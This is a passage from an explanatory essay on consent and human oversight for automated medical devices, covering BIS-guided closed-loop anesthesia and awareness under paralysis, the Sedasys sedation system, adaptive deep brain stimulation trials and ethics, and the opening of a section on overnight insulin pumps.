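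Most readings did not fall so far. Higher Plane of Anesthesia's *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* gives medians of 66 after suxamethonium and 73 after rocuronium. If a paralyzed patient woke up and her index was 66, the closed-loop controller in the example would respond roughly correctly, raising the dose from 100 to 140. If her index was 44, the controller would cut the dose to 85 while she was awake.

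Changing the brand of monitor does not solve the problem. *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* reports that this monitor also needs muscle activity to detect that someone is awake, and that it can give different results for the same EEG. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025), in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, played recordings from awake, paralyzed people into a third monitor. Its index of consciousness fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials. A hospital that added one of these monitors to check BIS could therefore get the same wrong reading from both.

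### How often patients are not fully unconscious

Ten volunteers cannot show how often patients wake up during real operations. The fifth National Audit Project (NAP5), a large British study, counted patients' reports of accidental awareness. Cook and Pandit put the rate at about one report per 20,000 general anesthetics. The rate was about 1 in 8,000 with a muscle relaxant and 1 in 136,000 without one. According to Pandit, Jonker and Nimmo, in *Neuromuscular blocking drugs*, 46% of general anesthetics in the United Kingdom included a relaxant, but 97% of the certain or probable reports came from patients who had received one.

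These figures miss patients who were aware but forgot it, or who remembered but never told anyone. Pavilion Health Today's *Largest ever study of awareness during general anaesthesia published* reports estimates as high as 1 in 600 when staff ask patients directly afterward.

The isolated forearm technique tests whether a patient is aware during the operation. An anesthesiologist inflates a cuff on the upper arm before giving the muscle relaxant, so that the hand can still move, and then asks the patient to squeeze. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a meta-analysis of 22 such studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point. *General Anesthesia* cites a response rate of 5% immediately after doctors inserted the breathing tube, with a higher rate among younger patients.

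A squeeze on command shows less than it may seem to. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* notes that the patients do not move their free hand spontaneously to raise the alarm. *Accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* adds that almost none of them remember anything and there is no evidence of psychological harm. Even so, some patients have responded while their EEG indicated adequate anesthesia, according to *The quantitative EEG in electroencephalogram-based brain monitoring during general anesthesia*. A controller could therefore be exactly on target while the patient can still follow an instruction.

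A patient who hears a request and carries it out may not be simply "absent", even if she never wonders what is happening to her. This does not mean that a third of surgical patients are awake in the ordinary sense. The worst case is the rare patient who is aware, paralyzed and able to remember the surgery later. She can perceive what is happening and want it to stop, but she cannot tell anyone. Some of these patients develop symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder or a lasting aversion to surgery.

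A muscle relaxant makes it harder to tell that a patient is awake. It prevents movement that might have alerted the anesthesiologist, and it removes the muscle activity that BIS partly relies on to detect wakefulness. In the evening operation, the same machine gives the patient a muscle relaxant, rocuronium, and uses BIS to set her propofol dose.

### Limits, alarms and handover

The FDA addresses this weakness in its non-binding guidance on closed-loop devices. It asks makers of EEG-based anesthesia systems to consider how muscle relaxants, movement and electrical surgical tools affect the reading. It also suggests limits on the dose rate, how fast the rate changes and the total dose, including drug the body has not yet responded to. A cap of 120 in the worked example would have prevented part of the first increase. If the pump stays at its limit for longer than expected and the patient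 is still not on target, the device should warn the clinician.

A machine enters fallback mode when it detects a fault. In the FDA's example, a sensor becomes disconnected while the machine is delivering a drug. The machine alerts the clinician and continues at a preset rate without feedback. If it stopped delivering propofol in the middle of an operation, the patient could wake up. To take over, the clinician needs to know how much drug the machine has given, how the patient's vital signs have changed and why the automatic mode ended. Before it resumes, the machine should prompt the clinician to enter any doses given by hand, or it might exceed its own dose limits.

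A loose sensor is fairly easy to detect, but a BIS of 44 from an awake, paralyzed patient may look normal and come with a clean signal, so nothing obvious would trigger an alarm or fallback mode. The anesthesiologist has to notice other signs, perhaps a racing heart or an empty propofol syringe.

People are not very reliable at this kind of checking. The FDA warns that clinicians may become complacent, lose skills they no longer practice, and show automation bias, the tendency to believe an automated system without verifying what it reports. A controller that works well can make checking harder by hiding a patient's decline. If a machine keeps raising a drug dose to hold blood pressure steady, the blood pressure alarm never goes off, and the clinician may not notice how much drug the patient now needs. The FDA therefore wants the display to show past as well as current doses.

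It also suggests letting trainees experience automation failures in simulations. If a manufacturer relies on the clinician to recognize an unsafe condition and intervene, the FDA asks for test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. This may be the most valuable recommendation, because writing "monitor the patient at all times" in a manual is much easier than showing that people still do it after three uneventful hours.

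### What the trials measured

Closed-loop systems are good at keeping the index near its target. In 2026 Felippe and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 17 trials with 1,898 patients in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) reports that automation increased the time within 10 points of the target by 17.6%. Patients spent less time with BIS below 40, which indicates overly deep anesthesia, and about the same time above 60. Clinicians could also remove patients' breathing tubes sooner. The two groups used similar amounts of propofol and of drugs to raise blood pressure.

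How much automation helps depends partly on how closely clinicians follow the index when they work by hand. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* found that the automated group spent 84.1% of the time with the index between 40 and 60, against 79.9% for the manual group. Another multicenter trial found 81.4% against 55.3%, a wider gap due mostly to the manual group's lower result.

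The main weakness of this evidence is that the trials judged the controllers by BIS, the same index the controllers used to set the dose. A machine that checks a number every few seconds will probably hold it steadier than a busy clinician, whether or not the number is accurate. If BIS stayed low while a paralyzed patient was waking up, the trial would have counted those minutes as a success. The earlier removal of breathing tubes is better evidence of a benefit to patients, because it does not depend on BIS.

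The trials were also too small to measure awareness. Even if all 1,898 patients had received a muscle relaxant, the NAP5 rate of 1 in 8,000 would predict only about 0.2 reported cases. The meta-analysis concludes that closed-loop systems have a superior safety profile in controlling anesthetic depth, but this is true only of depth as measured by BIS. *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, by Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, is based on a search for trials up to November 2022 and more cautiously calls the technology "a research tool with an uncertain risk/benefit profile".

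A better measure of unconsciousness would help automated anesthesia more than a better controller would. In 2023 MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences described a system that adjusted the propofol dose every 20 seconds in two macaques. The researchers compared the firing of neurons with larger brain rhythms and found that the power of rhythms between 20 and 30 cycles a second was a reliable marker of unconsciousness. In each of nine 125-minute sessions, they anesthetized an animal by hand for about 30 minutes, then let the controller take over and move the animal between two levels of unconsciousness. The controller kept the animal close to the target level throughout. But the system relied on recordings from inside the brain, and the team still has to find a marker that works with electrodes on a human scalp.

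*Clinical Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Decision Support System for General Anesthesia Management* (2026) compared an AI system called ZW-AA-001 with anesthesiologists at six Chinese hospitals. The system uses neural networks to suggest infusion rates and fixed rules for safety thresholds. The system did not treat anyone in the study. The researchers gave it the records of 1,008 completed operations and checked whether its suggestions matched what the anesthesiologists had done at about the same time.

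The adviser and the anesthesiologists agreed 73.3% of the time overall, but this figure is too high because it counts a match whenever both changed the propofol dose, even if one raised it and the other lowered it. Only 68.6% of the 5,463 matched changes were in the same direction, and the other 1,717 were in opposite directions. If those count as disagreements, overall agreement falls to about 53%. Agreement on the other drugs was 26.3%, largely because the adviser recommended treating blood pressure much more often than the anesthesiologists did. For example, it recommended a drug to lower blood pressure 1,509 times, and the anesthesiologists gave it 460 times.

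The study left out times when both sides did nothing, and including them would have raised the agreement. No independent experts judged who was right when the two sides differed, so the anesthesiologists may have been wrong in some of those cases. Still, an advisory system that so often recommends moving the dose in the opposite direction is not ready to control a pump by itself. Its developers say the anesthesiologist should keep full authority.

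### The rise and fall of Sedasys

AsisTIVA works with an anesthesiologist in the room. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, designed Sedasys so that a doctor and nurse could give propofol without one. It was for healthy or mildly ill adults having a colonoscopy or an examination of the upper digestive tract. Patients were supposed to be sedated lightly enough to press a button on a handset when they heard a prompt or felt a vibration. If a patient was slow to respond, the machine limited further increases in the dose.

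The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes the other safeguards. The starting maintenance rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and clinicians had to wait three minutes between increases. When the patient's oxygen level began to fall, the machine paused the drug and later resumed it at a lower rate. If breathing stopped or oxygen fell further, the machine stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. The clinician could still give an extra dose during these alarms, after a warning. According to NCSES's *Case study*, the machine could reduce the dose by itself, but only a clinician could increase it.

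The main trial, which did not require an anesthesiologist to be present, compared Sedasys with the usual sedatives in 1,000 patients. Colonoscopy patients in the Sedasys group had shorter or milder drops in oxygen, but the difference was not statistically significant for upper digestive examinations. Twelve of the 496 Sedasys patients (2.4%) became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of the 504 given the usual sedatives (1.0%). Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) said the system reduced risks associated with oversedation. That fits the oxygen results for colonoscopy, but the FDA listed the deeper sedation as a risk of the device.

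In May 2009, an expert panel voted eight to two for approval, with conditions. But the FDA refused in 2010, and the company appealed, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported at the time. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the refusal. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists among the society's concerns that the machine could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness. Although the society's members stood to lose work to the machine, the trial gives this safety concern some support.

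When the FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013, it required an anesthesia professional to be on site and ready to help. The person watching the patient had to have special training and no other task during the procedure. The FDA ordered two further studies to see whether it could drop the on-site requirement. One of them, with 866 patients, was going to test the clinicians' oversight as well as the machine, and a single confirmed failure to respond to an alarm would have been enough to keep the requirement.

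Sedasys went on sale in October 2014, and only a handful of US hospitals bought it. In 2015 Ethicon issued a recall because unapproved disinfecting methods had damaged the plastic of the control unit, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*. The company withdrew from the business in March 2016. Gapinski, in *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*, quotes its explanation that it wanted to invest in faster-growing products. NCSES blames opposition from anesthesiologists, the small number of approved procedures and the machine's limited capabilities, which left most hospitals with no financial reason to buy it. Neither explanation includes injuries to patients. The on-site requirement probably hurt sales too, because a hospital saves less with the machine if it still needs an anesthesia professional nearby.

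### Does "anesthesia" include the machine?

A patient who agrees to general anesthesia mainly agrees to be unconscious and free of pain during the operation, and she usually leaves the method to the anesthesiologist. Zaouter and colleagues describe pumps that already calculate infusion rates from a mathematical model of how the body handles the drug. Few people would say a patient has to approve the model. If a closed-loop system does the same job with the same drug, and an anesthesiologist is beside her and ready to take over, her consent to anesthesia plausibly covers its use.

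Consent becomes more doubtful when automation changes the risks or the people in the room. Someone who expects an anesthesiologist to sedate her has not agreed to a nurse with a machine, even if the machine is just as safe. In its summary for Sedasys, the FDA lists the two older ways of sedating patients and says that a patient should fully discuss them with a physician. If the controller is experimental, patients must also consent to the research itself. The Sedasys trial accepted only people who could understand and sign a consent form.

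US states differ on how much a doctor must disclose. Some require doctors to tell patients what a reasonable patient would want to know, and others require them to disclose what doctors normally tell their patients. The second test works badly for new technology because doctors have not yet settled on what to tell patients about it. Under the first, a patient could reasonably want to know that software will adjust her dose, especially if the hospital has only just started using it.

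The anesthesiologist, or the physician in charge of sedation, is the right person to tell the patient that a machine will adjust her drug. The FDA wants the manufacturer's instructions to explain how the device works, when it can fail and what the user has to do, but the user is the clinician, and the patient will probably never see those instructions. An anesthesiologist could say, "A machine will adjust your propofol, and I'll be with you and can take over at any time." This would take a few seconds, and a patient who disliked the idea could usually have a clinician adjust the same drug by hand.

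As in the Amsterdam sleep experiment, good oversight cannot make up for missing consent. In some teaching hospitals, medical students have practiced pelvic examinations on anesthetized patients who had agreed to surgery but not to this. Qualified doctors supervised the students. Defenders have argued that patients accept student involvement when they choose a teaching hospital, and that the examination is medically routine. But an examination for a student's education has a different purpose from one that the patient's operation requires, and the hospital could have asked her beforehand. The supervising doctor can make sure the student does no physical harm, but has no authority to consent for the patient.

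In April 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services told hospitals that they must obtain written informed consent before trainees perform breast, pelvic, prostate or rectal examinations for teaching, particularly on patients under anesthesia. A general agreement to surgery is therefore not enough, even when clinicians are present.

Purpose matters in the same way for automated anesthesia. If a hospital used a patient's operation to test new controller settings for the benefit of later patients, her consent to anesthesia would not cover the test, even with an anesthesiologist watching. The six Chinese hospitals also used patients' operations to evaluate a product, and their ethics committees waived consent because the researchers used only existing records that did not identify anyone. This evaluation is much easier to defend because it did not change the patients' treatment. The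 same waiver could not have covered a study in which the adviser controlled their propofol.

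## What does consent cover when a brain implant adjusts itself?

An automated anesthetic lasts a few hours, with a professional in the room. But the man with Parkinson's disease may live with his implant for many years, and between clinic visits he is the only person watching it. He agreed to the operation and later to the adaptive mode. Whether that agreement covers the implant's daily adjustments depends largely on how far it can move from settings he has already tried.

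### From brain signal to current

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes in one of two small regions that help control movement, the subthalamic nucleus or the globus pallidus internus, and connects them to a stimulator in the chest. In newer systems, the electrodes also record nearby electrical activity. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how one such system, the Medtronic Percept PC, uses the recording. A clinician finds the frequency between 8 and 30 cycles a second where the patient's signal peaks, usually in the beta band. The implant then tracks the signal's power in a narrow band around that peak.

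The clinician also sets two limits on the current. The upper limit is the highest safe current that controls the patient's symptoms when he is off his medication, with as few side effects as possible. The lower limit is the smallest current that controls the symptoms when he is on his medication. Earlier experimental systems could let the current fall to zero, and in at least one study this sometimes brought the symptoms back.

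In dual-threshold mode, the current rises while beta power is above an upper threshold, falls while it is below a lower one, and stays constant in between. To set the upper threshold, the clinician holds the current at its lower limit for 30 seconds and takes the patient's average beta power. The clinician then repeats this at the current's upper limit to set the lower threshold. By default, the current takes 2.5 minutes to ramp up and 5 minutes to ramp down.

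Suppose the man's limits are 2.0 and 3.0 milliamps and his thresholds are 10 and 20 units of beta power. Suppose also that the ramp times apply to the whole range, so the current rises by 0.4 milliamps a minute and falls by 0.2. These numbers are invented.

| Time | Beta power | Effect on the current | Current afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 15 | Stays the same | 2.4 mA |
| 10:10 | 24 for one minute, then 17 | Rises for one minute | 2.8 mA |
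| 10:40 | 8 for three minutes, then 12 | Falls for three minutes | 2.2 mA |
| 12:00 | 25 for five minutes | Rises for two minutes, then stops at the limit | 3.0 mA |

At 10:10 his last tablet is wearing off, and at 10:40 the next one takes effect. At noon he chops vegetables, and the movement contaminates the signal. The false reading raises the current just as a real one would, but the current stops rising at 3.0 milliamps, a level he has already experienced in the clinic.

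Koeglsperger and colleagues describe 2.5 and 5 minutes as update intervals, but Stanslaski and colleagues describe them as ramp times. If they are ramp times, the number of changes in a day depends on how often beta power crosses a threshold, and a count based on fixed intervals is only a rough estimate.

Single-threshold mode is much faster. If beta power stays above the threshold for a fraction of a second, the current rises to its upper limit in 250 milliseconds, and it falls just as quickly. In a patient with electrodes on both sides of the brain, when beta power crosses the threshold on one side, the current changes on both. In both modes, the thresholds and limits stay the same until a clinician reprograms them.

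Responsive stimulation for epilepsy also uses the brain's own signals, but the implant waits until it detects activity that may be the start of a seizure, then delivers a short burst of current to interrupt it. The patient and doctor both want the seizure to stop, so there is little doubt about what each burst is for.

Experimental devices for depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder have a much less obvious target. *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials* (Muñoz, Kostick and colleagues, 2020) quotes a researcher who imagined a device misreading a patient's happiness at a family wedding as hypomania, a mild form of mania. The device would adjust the stimulation, and the patient would suddenly be depressed again. In *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) expect future devices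 of this kind to use algorithms that keep learning from the patient's brain data, so the rule could change after the patient had agreed to it.

### What the ADAPT-PD trial found

The FDA approved Medtronic's adaptive system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025, according to Jones's *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation*. The main trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people in North America and Europe who were already stable on continuous stimulation. Clinicians spent up to two months adjusting the adaptive settings for each person. Participants who did well in both modes then spent 30 days in each, in random order and without knowing which mode was on. Those who did well in only one mode tried that one for 30 days.

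*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that the trial met its goal for 91% of people in dual-threshold mode and 79% in single-threshold mode. Participants kept diaries of their "on" time, when their symptoms were under control, and noted whether they had troublesome involuntary movements. The figures are less impressive than they look because a participant counted as a success if they lost less than two hours a day of "on" time without those movements, compared with continuous stimulation, and the researchers chose that cutoff after the fact.

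Koeglsperger and colleagues report that dual-threshold mode gave 22 people more good time than continuous stimulation and 13 people less, while single-threshold mode gave 13 people more and 16 people less. Only 45 of the 68 people who enrolled reached this stage, mostly because the others had an unsuitable signal or could not tolerate the adaptive settings. All participants knew when they had moved from continuous to adaptive stimulation, which could have affected their diaries and preferences.

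All but one of the side effects caused by stimulation resolved while clinicians were still adjusting the settings, and the trial recorded no serious problems with the device. But people who went back to continuous stimulation left the study, so the long-term results come from those who chose to keep the adaptive mode.

About 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed less good time with it. They may have valued something the diaries did not record, such as steadier days, or liked having the new treatment. Either way, a clinician who looked only at the diaries would have chosen differently for them.

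By June 2026, Florin and Kühn (2026) had described adaptive stimulation as part of routine clinical practice, though with remaining challenges. Early reports are encouraging but cover few patients. In *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, six of eight patients chose to stay in adaptive mode. Medicom's *Encouraging results for adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease* covers a 2025 conference report in which 60% of patients improved, 20% did not, and the rest were awaiting a result.

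Koeglsperger and colleagues point out that fully informed consent is difficult because nobody can yet predict who will benefit. A clinician can honestly tell the man that the adaptive mode is worth trying and that he can go back to continuous stimulation, but not that the adaptive mode will probably be better.

### Awake but unable to follow

The man cannot supervise his implant partly because it can adjust too quickly, but also because he usually will not know it is adjusting. He could keep up with a ramp of several minutes if he knew it was happening.

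Clinicians deliberately make the changes hard to feel. An earlier study found that whether patients noticed the stimulation, for example as tingling, depended on how fast the current changed. When ADAPT-PD clinicians set up single-threshold mode, they adjusted the threshold to control symptoms without causing tingling. Avoiding tingling is good medical practice, but it also removes the most direct sign that the implant has just changed the stimulation.

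Reviewing the record afterward would not help him much. The implant stores his beta power as ten-minute averages, which are too coarse to show a half-second burst. He would also need to know what the signal means. According to Koeglsperger and colleagues, beta activity explains only about 17% to 20% of the variation in the severity of movement symptoms between patients, and that figure doesn't measure how well it tracks changes in one person's symptoms.

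With a learned algorithm, even the rule it follows may be hard to understand. Schopp, D'Imperio and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Meaningful Explainability for NeuroAI*, cite a review in which only about 9% of studies of AI-enabled neurotechnology used any method for explaining the algorithm's output. They argue that most clinicians want to know which signals led to a recommendation and what it is likely to do to the patient, rather than every technical detail. Patients tend to care more about explanations, because they feel an opaque system undermines their consent.

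The most serious difficulty is that stimulation can affect mood and judgment. Estimates of how many people develop mania or hypomania after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus range from 4% to 15%. The symptoms often begin within three months of surgery and usually pass when clinicians change the settings. A patient who cannot follow each adjustment can still judge the results at the end of the week, unless the stimulation has impaired their judgment.

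### The patient who had to choose

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens and colleagues, 2004) describes an extreme case. Three years after a 62-year-old man began deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, doctors admitted him to hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts. A mood stabilizer did not help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment returned, but his movement worsened so much that he could not leave his bed.

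The doctors found no setting between the two states. Without stimulation, he could live in a nursing home with a clear mind but barely able to move. With it, he could live on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself fairly well. They judged him competent while stimulation was off, so they asked him to choose then. He chose stimulation and, in accordance with his wishes, was legally committed to the psychiatric ward.

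This was conventional stimulation, with no algorithm choosing the settings. Adaptive stimulation might not have helped him, because no level of current gave him both movement and a clear mind. Leentjens (2017) later explained that the margin between too little stimulation and too much had narrowed as the disease progressed. A current that is safe in the first year may therefore be unsafe in the fourth.

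Asking him while the stimulation was off seems right, because he was manic when it was on. But with it off he could not leave his bed, and this may have made the ward seem more attractive than it would have if he had been both well and mobile, which neither setting allowed.

His decision resembles a Ulysses contract, because he agreed to a state in which he would no longer be competent to change his mind. But unlike Margo's carers, his doctors could turn down the current and ask him again, and they had good reason to do so from time to time if it didn't cause him too much suffering.

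*On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) proposes making a similar check routine. If a patient with a stimulator seems unable to make a medical decision, clinicians would switch the device to its other state at least once, in case that restores the ability. Switching it either on or off can help. In one of the paper's invented examples, a woman with epilepsy can weigh a complex decision only when her stimulator is on, because without it she has seizures.

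They would also offer the check to patients who are competent, because stimulation can change what a competent person chooses. In another invented case, Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer, understands her options equally well with her stimulator on or off. When it is on, her mood is low and she turns down a difficult operation that might prolong her life. When it is off, she feels able to face the operation.

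Meier and D'Sa consider five ways to handle such a conflict. Clinicians could follow the choice Ruth makes in her usual state, her latest choice or her earliest one. They could show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask her to reconsider, or they could change the treatment options until she makes the same choice in both states. Meier and D'Sa do not choose among these. Showing her the reasons seems the best place to start because it leaves the decision with her, but she will still be reading them with the stimulator either on or off. Checking her choice in both states also takes time, because the effects of stimulation can take up to a few hours to fade, and a competent patient is free to refuse the check.

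An adaptive implant adds a complication because its current may change during the conversation. A clinician could hold the current steady while discussing an important decision, then discuss the decision again with the current at a different level.

### Patient X

Tesink and colleagues ask what happens when a device departs from the treatment the patient agreed to. Their hypothetical patient X has depression and receives an implant with a self-learning algorithm. Her doctors tell her that the algorithm will adapt the stimulation to her brain activity, and that the treatment aims to steady her mood by acting on the serotonin system, as her earlier antidepressants did.

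After several months, the device detects the start of a depressive episode and stimulates dopamine-dependent reward circuits in a pattern it has never used before. The episode never develops, but X feels a drug-like euphoria, becomes impulsive and has less self-control. Tesink and colleagues write that her consent arguably did not cover this stimulation, so it could infringe her rights over her own mind.

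They argue that a patient who agrees to an adaptive device, knowing it will adapt, has not consented to everything it might do. They compare the device to a surgeon who, while removing a cyst, notices spots that might indicate a disease that is not life-threatening and performs a second procedure without asking. The patient's consent does not cover the second procedure. If consent to an adaptive device covered anything it might do, the device would have a "carte blanche" that medical ethics does not normally give a surgeon.

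The analogy works well for X because both the circuit and the effect on her mind have changed, even though the purpose is still to prevent depression. It would be much weaker for the man with Parkinson's disease. When his current rises from 2.4 to 2.8 milliamps, the implant is carrying out the treatment he agreed to, through the same electrodes and within limits set in the clinic. That change doesn't need fresh consent, just as a surgeon doesn't need it for each stitch. The analogy therefore shows that consent to adaptation has limits, but not that every adjustment is a new intervention.

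### Can a device violate someone's rights?

Tesink and colleagues then ask who, if anyone, infringes X's rights. People usually hold rights against moral agents, so flashes of lightning that cause a seizure harm the person but do not infringe anyone's rights. They suggest that the device itself may infringe X's rights, relying on accounts that set a low bar for moral agency. On one influential account, by the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, a system is an agent if it is autonomous, interactive and adaptive, and a moral agent if its actions have moral consequences. It doesn't need to be conscious or deserve blame.

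On this view, neither the designer nor the doctor is the infringer. The designer wrote the algorithm but loses control over its choices as it learns. The doctor implanted the device but does not choose each stimulation pattern, and may learn of a pattern only after it has been delivered. She can switch the device off, but a nurse who could stop a surgeon is not the one operating, and the doctor's power to intervene likewise does not make her the infringer.

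Whether the device can infringe X's rights also depends on whether it is separate from her, because rights are usually held against others. Tesink and colleagues describe three possibilities.

- **Two agents.** X and the device act separately, and the device can interfere with her mind much as another person could. The dopamine stimulation could infringe her rights.
- **One agent.** The device is so involved in producing her thoughts and actions that it has become part of her, like the parts of her brain that supply information from her eyes. The euphoria would then be no more an infringement than a memory that comes to her unbidden.
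- **Hybrid agency.** X and the device sometimes act together and sometimes separately. The answer depends on which they were doing at the time, and this may be very hard to tell.

Tesink and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming the device can be a moral agent, and that many philosophers disagree. One of their examples suggests why the assumption is doubtful. They say that a cat that makes someone delirious by urinating in a water tank does not infringe that person's rights. Yet a cat acts on its own, responds to its surroundings and learns, and its behavior here seriously affects a person. It seems to meet the low bar at least as well as the implant does. They could reply that the implant, unlike the cat, has the job of treating a patient. But people gave it that job, which is a reason to look at what those people owed her.

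The assumption is even harder to apply to the devices now in clinical use. The implant for Parkinson's disease adjusts its current using a rule that it does not change, so it is adaptive only in a limited sense.

The argument about consent holds without the assumption. X agreed to a certain kind of treatment, and the maker and clinician had a duty to keep the device within it or ask her again. They may not have been able to predict the new pattern, but they could limit which electrodes the algorithm used and how strong the current became. The decision to give a learning algorithm free access to reward circuits was the one that needed X's consent.

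On the one-agent view, X loses her rights against the device as it becomes more closely involved in her thinking. Placing the duty on people also avoids this awkward result, because the company that made the device remains a separate party however well X and the device are integrated. Tesink and colleagues leave room for this, noting that the result holds only if no other person is infringing her rights.

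Suppose the maker tested the device carefully, the clinician set sensible limits, both told X about the remaining risks, and the euphoria still surprised everyone. On the duty-based view, X has suffered harm but perhaps nobody has wronged her, so we lose the claim, still open to Tesink and colleagues, that the device infringed her rights. They think this matters because a doctor can be complicit only if someone else has committed the main wrong. The difference is small in practice because, once the doctor knows what the device is doing, leaving it on is her own decision about X's treatment, and she needs X's consent for it.

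### Who is acting?

Goering, Klein and colleagues worry in *Staying in the Loop* that an implant that adjusts itself may take the person out of the control loop, particularly in psychiatry, where the device acts on moods and choices that people normally regard as their own. They propose that agency is relational, meaning that people often act with the support of others, and that a neural device could be part of that support.

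Brown (2019) notes in *Modulating Agency* that some people using brain stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder have had trouble telling whether an action was their own or a side effect. At each visit, a clinician could ask these patients whether the device is helping them do what they are trying to do, which would be more useful than asking whether it is a separate agent.

The relational view also gives relatives a role, since they may notice a change in mood first. But relatives have their own preferences. Brown retells the case of a woman whose husband wanted to live like a young man after his operation, when she had preferred him "always nice and quiet". From her account alone, a clinician could not tell whether the stimulation had made him impulsive or had given him back some of his life.

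Researchers who work on adaptive stimulation share many of these concerns. Muñoz and colleagues interviewed 23 of them and recorded which subjects came up.

| Concern | Share of the 23 researchers who raised it |
|---|---|
| Privacy and security of brain data | 91% |
| Risks and safety | 83% |
| Informed consent and patients' understanding | 74% |
| Automatic adjustment and programming | 65% |
| Patients' autonomy and control over stimulation | 57% |
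| Choosing suitable patients | 39% |
| Effects on personality and identity | 30% |

The group is so small that one person accounts for about four percentage points, and researchers who raised a concern did not necessarily think it was insoluble. One researcher doubted whether patients can really consent to continual adjustment, because "it's almost as though the intervention is changing at each time point". Others were less worried, saying that patients trust the people who program the device and can switch to conventional stimulation whenever they like. The interviews did not include patients, who may see their own control differently.

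### Limits, renewed consent and patient controls

Limits on stimulation are the only safeguard that works as fast as the implant does. Medtronic says its system adjusts stimulation automatically between a minimum and a maximum that the clinician sets. Tesink and colleagues object that a device cannot always wait for a doctor's approval, because a seizure or an acute episode may need treatment at once. A fixed limit avoids this problem because it caps the current without anyone having to approve anything at the time.

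But limiting the current does not necessarily limit its effects. Leentjens's patient became manic after three years of treatment, so clinicians need to check the limits again as the disease changes. For a learning device like X's, the limits would have to specify which circuits the device may stimulate as well as the maximum current.

Renewed consent deals with changes that people make to the system. *Five questions every neurosurgeon should ask before implanting an AI-enabled neural device*, by Tavallaii, Di Ieva and DeGaetano, describes an imagined patient who is doing well 18 months after surgery, but whose algorithm has changed twice in that time and is no longer the version on the consent form. The paper recommends that consent forms distinguish between the device and the algorithm, and that surgeons know who can change the algorithm and what would prompt an update.

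Patients asked to consent again after every software fix would soon sign without reading. A new request makes sense when an update changes the signal the device uses, the circuit it stimulates, the range of the current or the purpose of the treatment, or when it replaces a fixed rule with one that learns. Patients must also have a real option to refuse the update, which may be difficult to provide if the maker stops supporting the old version. Tavallaii and colleagues mention that people with the Argus II retinal implant lost support for it after the program ended.

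Patient controls help with problems the person can notice. Participants in ADAPT-PD could pause the adaptive mode at any time and return to their earlier continuous settings, then tell the clinician. This is a good form of withdrawal because it returns them to a treatment they know, whereas switching everything off might leave some of them unable to move. A researcher in the interviews suggested that the device could alert the patient before lowering the current, so the patient could override it. That might work for a change that takes several minutes, if the alerts were rare, but it could not work for one that takes a quarter of a second.

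Giving patients more control over an implant does not always make it safer. Several researchers were reluctant to let patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder adjust stimulation of the reward system, because the patients might overuse it. A reasonable compromise is to let patients return to a familiar setting whenever they want, but not increase the stimulation beyond the clinician's limit.

None of this helps much if the stimulation makes X euphoric, because she would be unlikely to want to press the button, and her approval of the euphoria would be weak evidence that she had agreed to it. Muñoz and colleagues suggest that patients discuss in advance when a clinician may step in, and choose someone close to them who can help. While his mood is steady, the man with Parkinson's disease could agree that if his wife reports a worrying change, the clinic may return him to his old continuous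 settings for a few days and then ask him what he wants. Her report alone would not decide which settings he keeps, because he may simply be happier in a way she dislikes.

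## What may a device do to a person who is asleep?

The man with the implant can judge at the end of the week whether he is moving better, but a sleeper may not know in the morning that a device did anything. Unlike a patient under anesthetic, she can be woken, so an overnight device can either act silently or wake her. This choice is fairly easy for devices that regulate breathing or blood sugar, because she can say beforehand what she wants from them and check the record afterward. Devices that target her memory or dreams are harder to justify, since she may be unable to tell what they did and someone else may have chosen what she hears.

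### Adjust the pump or sound the alarm

In a hypothetical case, a woman with type 1 diabetes goes to bed wearing a glucose sensor and an insulin pump. Her body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. About every five minutes, the sensor sends a reading to an algorithm, which predicts her future glucose level and adjusts the pump's rate. In most commercial systems, the algorithm follows a rule that engineers wrote, although some systems adjust the rule to the user's recent insulin needs.

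At two in the morning, a sleeping woman's glucose is 100 milligrams per deciliter and falling, so her insulin pump cuts her insulin without waking her. By three, her glucose has fallen to 60. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, and she now needs sugar, which only she or somebody else in the house can fetch, so an alarm sounds.

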